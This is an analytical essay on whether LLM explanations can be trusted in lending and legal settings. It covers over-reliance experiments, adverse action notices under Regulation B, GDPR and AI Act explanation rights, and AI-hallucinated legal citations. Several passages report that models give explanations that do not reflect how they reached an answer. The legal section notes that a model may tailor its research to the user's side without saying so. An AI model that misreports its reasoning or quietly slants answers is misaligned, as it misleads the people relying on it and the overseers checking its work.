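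Participants who also had to answer the questions themselves were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's probability, even though their trust was better placed. They chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the LLM was right in 39% of those cases. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful only to someone who can find a better one or pass the question on. The participants had nobody to ask, whereas a loan officer could send doubtful cases to a senior colleague.

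### Designs meant to reduce over-reliance

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by about six. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of that reduction.

Showing sources alone may not be the best design for a more accurate LLM. Theta was wrong half the time, far more often than a good product would be. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered correctly in 74% of cases with sources and an explanation, 72% with an explanation alone, 69% with sources alone and 63% with neither. By the same calculation, showing both is better than showing sources alone once the LLM is right more than 57% of the time. A bank that cares most about avoiding rare wrong decisions might still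 prefer sources alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, but when Onweller and colleagues checked citations in LLM research reports, only 39% to 77% of the cited claims passed. Showing links could therefore help less in practice, or lend credibility to an unsupported answer.

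Visible contradictions also made people more careful. When an answer was wrong, people agreed with its explanation 83.3% of the time if the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time if it contradicted itself. The researchers had not planned this comparison. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain a contradiction, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the questions.

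In all three cases, Theta's explanation contradicted its answer and, unusually, included the facts a reader needed to correct it, but about 70% of people still agreed with Theta. For example, when asked whether lungs or skin contain more water, Theta answered "skin", then said that skin is 64% water and lungs are 83%.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. They did not test this, and such software would miss an explanation that is wrong but consistent. Readers might trust that explanation more because the software highlighted nothing.

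Another proposal is to show arguments on both sides. Sarkar favours this, as do Herrewijnen and colleagues. Palta and colleagues' ratings show its effect on common-sense questions.

| Arguments shown | Social situations: right answer | Social situations: wrong answer | General knowledge: right answer | General knowledge: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
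| For and against | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Showing both arguments removed the boost that a one-sided argument gave to wrong answers, but it also lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.75 on the social questions and 0.65 on the others. As a result, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from 1.77 with no arguments to 0.97 with both on the social questions, and from 1.94 to 1.46 on the others.

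This is a reason for caution about the design, but it doesn't refute it. Palta and colleagues point out that their arguments add no evidence and only describe circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely. The participants also knew enough to answer everyday questions without help. A loan officer, by contrast, might learn something from seeing that the applicant's debts take 37.5% of her income but she has never missed a payment. The value would come from the facts on each side, and a model can write two fluent arguments that contain no facts.

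Readers' own effort may also matter. *Learning Through Dialogue*, a 2026 study of conversations with an LLM, found that asking for help was associated with larger gains in confidence among people who showed insight in the conversation and smaller gains among those who did not. The paper interprets this as a benefit of active reflection. The result is a correlation, and higher confidence does not necessarily mean better judgment.

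### When checking is cheaper than solving

A justification is most useful for catching errors when the reader can check it with what she has, in less time than working out the answer would take. Zhou and colleagues compare their students to people reviewing code that someone else wrote. A loan officer might need an hour to prepare a 40-line affordability calculation but only ten minutes to check one, because every figure is either on the form or follows from an earlier line.

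The saving disappears when the explanation depends on facts she doesn't have. If the model writes that the applicant's employer is in a declining industry, the officer has to research the industry, which is the work the model was supposed to do for her. Theta's participants had the same problem. They could check whether 213 million is two-thirds of 430 million, but they had to take both population figures on trust unless they opened a source.

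Checking the text does not show why the model gave its answer, but readers often assume that the text explains this too. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its replies included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Several pointed to the step-by-step form of its maths solutions, and one thought a citation implied that the information had come from that source.

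Explanations made Hong and Roth's volunteers much more confident in predicting a model's answers but hardly more accurate. The loan officer could become overconfident in the same way. After confirming that 900 is 37.5% of 2,400, she might feel sure she knows why the model refused the applicant, even though she checked nothing about the postcode.

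## Reasons owed to customers and supervisors in finance

A loan officer who is confident but wrong about why a model refused an applicant may give the applicant a false reason, which can be illegal. The rules differ on who can demand a reason, what the reason is for, and whether it must be the one that actually decided the case. An applicant may want to correct an error, improve her chances or challenge the refusal. A supervisor, a public authority that oversees banks, mainly wants to know whether the bank controls its models, so patterns across thousands of decisions matter more to it than a single refusal.

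### The adverse action notice

In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must give them an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, is responsible for the regulation.

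Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender has 30 days after it receives a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can put the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. If it only tells her of the right, she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to reply. This is far more time than a live display allows, so a lender that can't test an explanation within seconds can still test it before sending the letter.

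The notice must give the principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score. "Our AI system rated your application as high risk" would presumably be insufficient too, since it doesn't name anything about the applicant that counted against her.

The official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender therefore can't give a valid ground for refusal as its reason if it actually refused for a different one. This is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, but it requires little detail. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. If a credit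 scoring system made the decision, however, the lender must disclose every principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to repayment, such as the age of the applicant's car.

The words "actually considered" are hard to apply to an LLM. The model processes the whole application, so in a loose sense it considers everything in it, including debts that made no difference. On that reading, a bank could call almost any unfavourable item a reason. The requirement that a reason be "principal" should prevent this. If the model would have refused the applicant just as readily with debt payments of 200, her debts were not a principal reason.

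The CFPB's more detailed advice on selecting reasons covers scoring systems and judgmental systems, in which a person makes the decision. Reasons from a scoring system must be factors that the system scored, and reasons from a judgmental system must be factors that the person actually reviewed. This advice doesn't fit an LLM that reads an application and writes "refuse", because the LLM assigns no points and isn't a person, though the general requirement that reasons be accurate still applies.

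A lender can't give a credit bureau's explanation of an applicant's score as its own reasons for refusing a loan. The Fair Credit Reporting Act may require the lender to list the key factors that lowered the score, but the CFPB treats that as a separate duty because those factors are not necessarily why the lender refused the loan.

### What remains of the 2022 and 2023 circulars

In May 2022, the CFPB (2022) announced a circular, a published statement of how it understood the law, confirming that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when they use complex algorithms. The law firm Cooley explained in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) that if a model is so complex that the lender can't say why it refused someone, using the model may itself break the law.

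The CFPB issued a second circular in September 2023, later published in the government's official journal (CFPB, 2024). It described an algorithm that refuses an applicant because of her profession. The reason "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law, even if the lender regards profession as a sign of future income. A bank that refused someone because of her postcode (ZIP code, in the US) would be unlikely to satisfy it with "debts too high", which doesn't describe that factor even in broad terms. The circular also warned against vague reasons, so a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

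Neither circular is in force. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* records that the CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents the agency withdrew that day. According to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, the agency was still reviewing its guidance and the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) adds that the CFPB did not question the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice.

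The withdrawal did not end lenders' duty to give accurate reasons. The 2023 circular stated that such documents impose no legal requirements on lenders, so the duty never depended on them. A copy of the federal regulations that CustomsMobile last checked for updates on August 24, 2026 still contains the rule that a lender can't just tick the closest reason on a sample form if that isn't the factor it used. Lenders no longer have the agency's worked examples for algorithms, and they may fear enforcement less.

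The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, none of them to adverse action notices. One still matters to loan applicants because it removes the regulation's support for disparate-impact claims. These claims challenge a practice because it disproportionately harms a protected group, and they do not require proof that the lender intended to discriminate.

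Suppose the bank's model refuses people from postcodes where most residents belong to one ethnic group. The applicant has the same right as before to learn that her postcode was a principal reason, but she can do less with the information. She could still argue that the bank deliberately used postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity, though that is much harder to prove.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

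European data protection law gives people another way to get an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading judgment on what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025).

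A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the Court calls CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. But the information it supplied, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

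This was worse than leaving out a factor, because the explanation she received supported the opposite decision. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself, and the agency objected that it would have to reveal trade secrets. A federal court ruled for CK in 2019, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had already told her enough. She then went to the administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert.

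The expert thought she should receive, at a minimum, the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should disclose a list of other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much.

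The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, however complex the calculation. It was meant to help her understand the reasons for the decision so that she could state her view and contest it. If the score the agency reported was not the one used in the refusal, the agency had to explain how it had reached the one that was used.

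Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficient explanation. A bank therefore couldn't meet its obligation by printing several pages of an LLM's chain of thought, even if somebody had proved that every line was faithful. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept something much simpler, namely telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

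A re-run test produces that kind of information. The bank might write, "We re-ran your application and refused it in 90% of tests with your postcode and 25% with a different one." An applicant can understand this and dispute it. If the bank instead takes a reason such as "debts too high" from the model's output without testing it, she may understand it just as easily, but she won't know which criteria the bank actually applied.

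CK did not get everything the expert had recommended. If the disputed material contains trade secrets or other people's data, the Court requires the company to give it to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that normally denied access when trade secrets were at stake.

An authority or court that has a scoring formula can check whether the formula produces the score. A bank that uses another company's LLM may not have the model's parameters, and a judge couldn't read a reason from them anyway. The prompt, the records of the decision and the test results would be more useful.

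### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

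Article 86 could help an applicant whose case a loan officer reviewed. The right that CK used is aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might argue that it doesn't cover a refusal in which an officer was involved. Article 86 has no such condition, although it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It doesn't repeat the Court's phrase "actually applied", but an explanation that misdescribed the system's role would hardly be meaningful.

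The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems in 2026, and it is debatable whether this also delays the right in Article 86. That right belongs to individuals and is separate from the chapter on how companies must build and run high-risk systems, so delaying the chapter need not delay the right. The right exists only for high-risk systems, though, and a bank could argue that nobody can use it until the rules for classifying systems apply. An applicant whose refusal was fully automated can avoid the dispute by relying on the GDPR.

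### What US supervisors expect

Supervisors' demands concern how a bank manages its models, and applicants can't use them to obtain a reason for a decision. On April 17, 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, replaced their main guidance on model management, a 2011 document known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's new document is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

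SR 26-2 describes how a bank should develop, test and monitor models, and recommends that independent experts with enough standing to force changes challenge the models. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It mentions interpretability measures only as one practical way to assess whether a model's design is sound, alongside comparison with other models.

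A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that replaced a conventional statistical scoring model with an LLM to decide on loans would therefore move from a system that the guidance covers and that is fairly easy to explain to one that is outside the guidance and much harder to explain.

The footnote that excludes these tools from the guidance also states that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for them. The guidance isn't binding, even for the models it covers, but supervisors can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. ECOA and Regulation B apply whatever technology a bank uses, so it still owes a refused applicant accurate reasons.

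The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and its examiners' handbook on model risk. It said the agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and creates no duties, so it won't by itself establish how banks should test an LLM's reasons.

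### How much explanation a better model should excuse

Seven months earlier, by contrast, the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, had published *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), which recommends that authorities extend their guidance to the AI models that banks now use. One of its examples of good practice was the OCC's handbook, since withdrawn, which told banks to decide whether a hard-to-assess model was explainable enough for its purpose.

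The paper separates explanations of how a model behaves in general, which developers and supervisors need, from explanations of one output, which customers need. It then lists five faults in methods, such as estimated Shapley values and counterfactuals, that explain a model after it has produced an answer.

- The explanation may not represent the model's actual decision.
- A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
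- An explanation that holds for some cases may not hold for a wider population.
- Nobody has an accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

Without an accepted measure, a bank can't easily show that it has avoided the other faults. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest using several methods together. That helps if the methods have different weaknesses, but agreement between them isn't proof, especially if they all rely on the same unrealistic changes to an application.

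In their view, LLMs are even harder to explain, because the output varies from run to run and a bank that buys access to a model may never learn what data the developer trained it on. They also doubt that a model's written reasoning reliably reflects how it reached its conclusion. They think this lack of explainability may restrict LLMs to low-risk activities, which would exclude loan decisions.

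They nevertheless don't want explainability to be an absolute condition. They would first require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones under a variety of conditions. Authorities could then allow a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better".

Such a waiver would come with safeguards, including frequent tests of whether the outputs are stable, continuous monitoring, human oversight and automatic mechanisms to stop the model in extreme situations. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, authorities could allow only certain uses or set a minimum for the calculated amount. The paper also notes that Canada's banking supervisor and a research institute disagree that complex models always predict better than interpretable ones.

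Accepting less explanation in return for better performance is reasonable for many of a bank's internal models. If a complex model is better at detecting fraudulent payments, and the bank can measure its errors, a supervisor may sensibly accept that nobody can explain every alert. The case is much weaker for loan refusals, where performance means predicting who will repay. A model could do that very well while relying on postcodes. Stability tests wouldn't expose the problem, because a model that always penalises the same postcodes would pass them.

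A supervisor also can't waive what a bank owes to someone else. Regulation B has no exception for lenders with unusually accurate models, and the Court of Justice ruled out complexity as an excuse. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recognise that the guidance they reviewed largely omits duties to customers. If their waiver covered lending, a bank could satisfy its supervisor and still be unable to send the applicant a lawful letter.

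### Drafting the notice

Suppose the bank asks its LLM why it refused the applicant. The model replies that her debt payments take 37.5% of her income, above the bank's limit of 35%. An employee turns this into a draft notice:

> We cannot approve your loan application. The principal reason is that your debt payments are too high in relation to your income.

Below this, the bank would add its name and address, the standard statement that federal law bans discrimination in lending, and the name of the agency that enforces that law.

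The bank's only evidence for the reason stated in the draft is the model's own explanation, and such explanations can mislead. The draft otherwise looks fine. It is specific, the applicant will understand it, and anyone can check the figures behind it. It also sensibly leaves out the comparison with the 35% limit, which Regulation B doesn't require and which the model might have invented even if the debts did count.

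The notice could be wrong in different ways, depending on which version of the loan example is true.

| What produced the refusal | What is wrong with the draft | Accurate principal reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The postcode alone | It gives a false reason | Postcode |
| Debts and postcode together | It omits a principal reason | Debts, postcode |
| Either debts or postcode | It arguably omits a principal reason | Debts, postcode |

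The accurate notices in the last two rows are identical, and Regulation B doesn't require the bank to tell the applicant whether paying off her debts would be enough. The Court of Justice suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which would be more useful to her.

### Evidence for a true notice

To find out which reasons are true, the bank needs to know exactly what the model received and did. It should keep the following records:

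- the application as the model received it, including anything that the software fetched from a database
- the instructions and lending policy in the prompt, the exact version of the model, and its settings
- the full output, with the raw reasoning if the provider supplies it, or a reasoning summary clearly marked as a summary
- which stage of the process refused the application, and any change that a loan officer made
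- every altered application that the bank tested, with the results, including any that contradict the reason in the notice

The version matters because the developer may update or retire the model before anyone looks into the case, and a test on a later model shows only what that later model would do. The last item is meant to stop a bank from repeating tests until it finds support for the reason it prefers.

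The bank can then extend the earlier re-run test to include payments of 200. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Her postcode | Another postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Payments of 900 | 18 of 20 refused | 5 of 20 refused |
| Payments of 200 | 16 of 20 refused | 2 of 20 refused |

Changing the postcode lowers the refusal rate by 65 or 70 percentage points. Reducing the debts lowers it by only 10 or 15, and with so few runs those differences could easily be due to chance. The Shapley values are 67.5 points for the postcode and 12.5 for the debts. On this evidence, the postcode is a principal reason and the debts are at most a minor one, so the bank can't honestly send the draft.

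An honest notice would give "postcode" as the reason. Few banks would want to send that notice, and their reluctance should make them ask whether the model ought to use postcodes at all. The bank might correct the model and assess the application again. If the corrected model refuses her and tests confirm that her debts are the reason, the original sentence becomes true of the new decision. The bank would break the rule if it kept the old decision and changed only the stated reason.

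The result depends on what the bank compares her with. Her debt payments of 900 hardly matter if the bank replaces them with 200, but they might if it replaces them with zero. Regulation B's advice for scoring systems addresses the same problem by comparing the applicant with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. The bank could do something similar by taking its replacement values from applications that the model narrowly approved.

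Even then, the bank couldn't be sure its method is acceptable. The CFPB describes some methods of selecting reasons from a scoring system and allows others that produce substantially similar results. The methods it describes need a score for each factor, which an LLM doesn't produce, so the bank has nothing to compare its results with. It would have to rely on the general requirement that the reasons be accurate.

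Random variation causes another problem. Suppose the model refuses an applicant in 10 runs out of 20, and no single detail of her application makes much difference. If the bank ran the model once and refused her, the most accurate explanation is partly that she was unlucky. No bank would put this in a letter, and it's hard to see how it could count as a specific reason. The bank could run the model several times before deciding and send close cases to a loan officer, who would then have to give their own reasons.

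At eighty runs per refusal, testing just two details would take 800,000 runs for 10,000 refusals. Testing a sample would take fewer runs, but Regulation B has no exception for reasons that are usually right.

### Letting a scorecard decide

The bank could avoid most of these problems by making the decision with a transparent scoring model and using an LLM only to word the notice. The simplest such model is a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and approves anyone who reaches a fixed pass mark, say 100.

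| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments in relation to income | 12 | 30 | 28 |
| Payment history | 38 | 36 | 37 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 16 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 22 | 20 | 23 |
| Total | 82 | 102 | 118 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, the applicant lost 18 points on her debts and 6 on length of residence. Compared with all applicants, she lost 16 on debts and 20 on length of residence. Regulation B accepts either comparison, but they rank the same two factors differently, so the main reason depends on which one the bank uses, even if its model is completely transparent. With either comparison, the bank can calculate the reasons instantly and show anyone how it did so.

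Her postcode isn't on the scorecard, so it can't affect the total directly. Length of residence might still disadvantage some groups more than others, but the bank can see that it is using this factor and decide whether to keep it. The scorecard also falls within SR 26-2, so the bank has its supervisors' guidance on how to validate it.

The LLM then only has to turn the two reasons into a clear letter, perhaps in the applicant's own language. It can still make mistakes, such as adding that her job seems insecure or replacing both reasons with the vague phrase "your financial profile". The bank can catch these by comparing the letter with the list of reasons, which is far easier than finding out what an LLM based a decision on. For a plain two-line notice, a fixed template would be safer, and the LLM would add little.

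An LLM is more useful for answering questions afterwards, if it runs the scorecard instead of guessing. If the applicant asks what would happen with payments of 200, it might find that her debts would then earn 36 points, for a total of 106. Because this result comes from the scorecard that makes the decision, the LLM can correctly tell her that she would pass, as long as the bank doesn't change the scorecard before she applies again.

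A scorecard can't use the information in a letter in which the applicant explains that she missed a payment while in hospital, and it may predict defaults less accurately than a more complex model. The bank can measure the difference in accuracy on its own past loans before it decides which to use. It could also use an LLM to extract facts from documents and pass them to the scorecard, but then a misread income of 240 would lead the bank to refuse her wrongly while describing the scoring correctly. The bank would need to show her the extracted figures so that she could correct them.

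The arrangement also works only if the scorecard makes the decision. The CFPB's interpretation requires the reasons to come from the part of a combined system that the applicant failed. If she passes the scorecard and an LLM then reviews her file and rejects her, the bank can't use the scorecard's reasons in the notice. If her score falls in a middle band and the LLM's review leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the review, so the bank still has to work out why the LLM rejected her.

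## Reasons in legal practice and in court

Suppose the refused applicant sues the bank for giving her a false reason. Her lawyer might have an LLM write the legal argument, the judge might have one draft the ruling, and the bank might offer its own model's explanation as evidence that it refused her because of her debts. The three texts could be equally well written, but they must meet different legal requirements.

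The lawyer's argument has to be sound, and the statutes and earlier cases it relies on (its authorities) have to be real. The court doesn't need to know how she thought of the argument, so faithfulness hardly matters there. It matters a great deal for the ruling, which has to give the grounds on which the judge decided, and for the bank's evidence, which has to be open to challenge.

### The lawyer's argument

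A lawyer argues for her client, so her argument is not meant to report why she believes anything. If an LLM finds the right precedent through a chance association of words, the precedent still binds the court, and the judge and the opposing lawyer can read it for themselves.

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association, the largest organisation of US lawyers, advised that lawyers who use generative AI need a reasonable understanding of what it can and can't do. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task, so a list of ideas may need less checking than a court filing. Before filing anything, they must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own rules for lawyers.

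In June 2025, the English High Court dealt with two failures to check citations in a single judgment. In *Ayinde*, a barrister's argument about a homeless man's housing cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI to write it. The court didn't decide how the citations had got there, but still referred her to her regulator. In *Al-Haroun*, a claim for £89 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

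Judge Leonie Brinkema of the US federal court in eastern Virginia similarly warned in June 2026 that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*.

An invented case is the easiest false citation to catch because a search for its name finds nothing. In *Al-Haroun*, many of the real cases did not support the points the lawyer cited them for, and that kind of error takes longer to find.

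| What is wrong | Example | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | The 18 cases in *Al-Haroun* | Searching for it |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | *Miranda v. Arizona*, about police questioning, cited for a right to same-sex marriage | Reading it |
| The case is real and still stands, but it describes a rule that a higher court has since overturned | A case that describes the old US standard for abortion laws | Tracing the history of the rule as well as the case |

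The last two examples come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led test of legal research products that search a legal database and then write an answer with citations. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance, so they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the products got wrong. There were 80 general legal questions, 70 that depended on the place or date, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that contained a false premise. The researchers entered each question by hand and checked the answers against the law.

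They counted a response as a hallucination if it stated something false or wrongly claimed that a source supported a correct statement. A response was incomplete if the product declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations for its key points.

The three products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their responses. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two and was accurate 42% of the time. Lexis+ AI was accurate 65% of the time. Ask Practical Law AI, which, like Westlaw, belongs to Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions.

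Incomplete responses can make a product look safer than it is. If Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in at least 17 of every 100 responses, and at most 40 of the 100 were complete, then more than two in five of its complete responses were wrong or wrongly sourced. That rate is about as bad as that of Westlaw's product, while the rate for Lexis+ AI is about one in five.

These results are for products from the first half of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the researchers tested the old one. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of three other legal products and ChatGPT, all of which scored higher overall than a group of lawyers. The comparison didn't include the LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products, so it can't show whether those have improved.

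The advertising for these products relied on a narrow meaning of "hallucination". LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues think this could be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case. But Judge Brinkema wrote that opinion, and hardly any later case outside the same dispute has cited it.

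Magesh and colleagues argue that misreadings of real cases may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. They are also probably underrepresented in reports of sanctions, since an opponent can more easily complain that a case doesn't exist than that it has been misread.

How the model arrived at its argument does matter to the lawyer in one respect, because she has to tell a US court about controlling decisions that go against her client, even if her opponent misses them. If the prompt shows which side she is on, the model may tailor its answer to that side without disclosing this, as models often did in the experiments by Gema and colleagues. Checking the cases it cited won't reveal any it left out. She can reduce the risk by running the research again as if she represented the bank.

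### The judge's reasons

Suppose the judge rules for the bank because he thinks the applicant's expert witness was evasive. He gives an LLM the case file and the outcome and asks it to draft his reasons. The model writes that the expert ran too few tests, and the judge signs the draft. The applicant appeals and shows that the expert's 80 runs were plenty, but she has no chance to answer the judge's view that the expert was evasive, which lost her the case.

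Courts differ on how much judges may use AI in preparing their reasons. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in 2025, makes them personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text but recommends against using it for legal research or analysis. Judges there don't generally have to disclose their preparatory work. The New South Wales guidelines, which took effect in February 2025, are stricter. Judges there should not use generative AI to formulate their reasons or to assess evidence. Canada's Federal Court committed in 2023 not to use AI in making its judgments without first consulting the public.

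Some judges have disclosed using an LLM. In *VP Evans v HMRC*, a 2025 tax dispute about access to documents, Judge Christopher McNall said he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the papers and had checked the summaries. He hadn't used it for legal research, and he made clear that the decision was his own.

In 2023, a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, included ChatGPT's answers to his legal questions in a ruling on whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's treatment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and found no breach of due process, because Padilla had reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT.

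Having a model draft the reasons after the judge has decided protects the parties from a decision made by a machine, but it makes the model's text a worse account of the decision. The model played no part in the decision, so unless the judge provides the actual grounds, the draft will contain whatever grounds fit the file. This is the core of the objection that such reasons are not the court's.

Defenders of the practice can reply that judges have always worked this way. Many reach a view during the hearing and write their reasons weeks later, often from a clerk's draft. On this view, a judge who signs a judgment adopts its grounds, even if they don't describe how the judge reached the decision. Lower courts may have to follow those grounds, and the losing party can attack them on appeal but can't appeal against the judge's private thoughts.

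The reply explains why a judge can properly sign words that someone else wrote, but it leaves out how writing affects the decision. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify the result they had in mind, failed, and changed the result. An LLM removes this check because it can write for either side, as GPT-4o did for Palta and colleagues. If the judge asks it to justify a ruling for the bank, a fluent draft is no evidence that the bank should have won.

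Appeal courts also test some reasons much better than others. A higher court can correct a mistake of law from the text alone, but it usually defers to the trial judge about which witnesses to believe, so a made-up reason for disbelieving the expert would probably survive an appeal. A US appeal court can also uphold a correct result on grounds the trial judge never gave, so the commitment is looser than the reply suggests.

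American law is stricter with government agencies. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have upheld an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. In 2019, the Supreme Court applied a kind of faithfulness test when the Commerce Department wanted to add a citizenship question to the census. The department said the answers would help enforce voting rights law. The Court accepted that the law allowed such a question, but found that the department's reason seemed contrived and sent the matter back. An official who lets an LLM supply a respectable reason after the decision risks having that decision sent back too.

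A judge who wants a language model's help with the prose could write down the decisive points before using it, then check that the draft contains those points and no new ones. This would prevent the model from inventing his reasons, though the points he wrote down might still not be his real reasons, given how poorly people explain their choices.

The problem is different if the model also recommends the outcome. Some researchers have had models work through a legal syllogism (the rule, the facts, then the conclusion) before predicting a judgment, and have presented the result as more explainable. Barez and colleagues warn that plausible legal reasoning can mask biases a model learned in training. The syllogism would make a bad rule or a missing fact easier to spot, but wouldn't show that the model had reached its prediction that way. A judge who followed the recommendation because the syllogism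 convinced him could honestly give the syllogism as his reason without knowing why the model had recommended that side.

### Evidence from a machine

A party can cross-examine an expert witness but not an LLM. In US federal courts, an expert who relies on AI must satisfy Rule 702, which requires reliable methods and enough data. The rule doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the AI's output without an expert. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

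A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the Rule 702 standards to the output itself. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules released a first version for public comment in August 2025. It covered "machine-generated" evidence, which many people thought too broad. The American Association for Justice objected that the rule could delay routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Other critics feared that the cost of technical experts would favour the richer side.

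The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 but decided not to send it forward. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, reported the decision and the new text to the body above the committee in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The rewritten rule covers AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. Whoever offers the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert who can explain how the system produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice.

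None of this is in force. The committee would have to publish the new version for comment again, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at an October meeting struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

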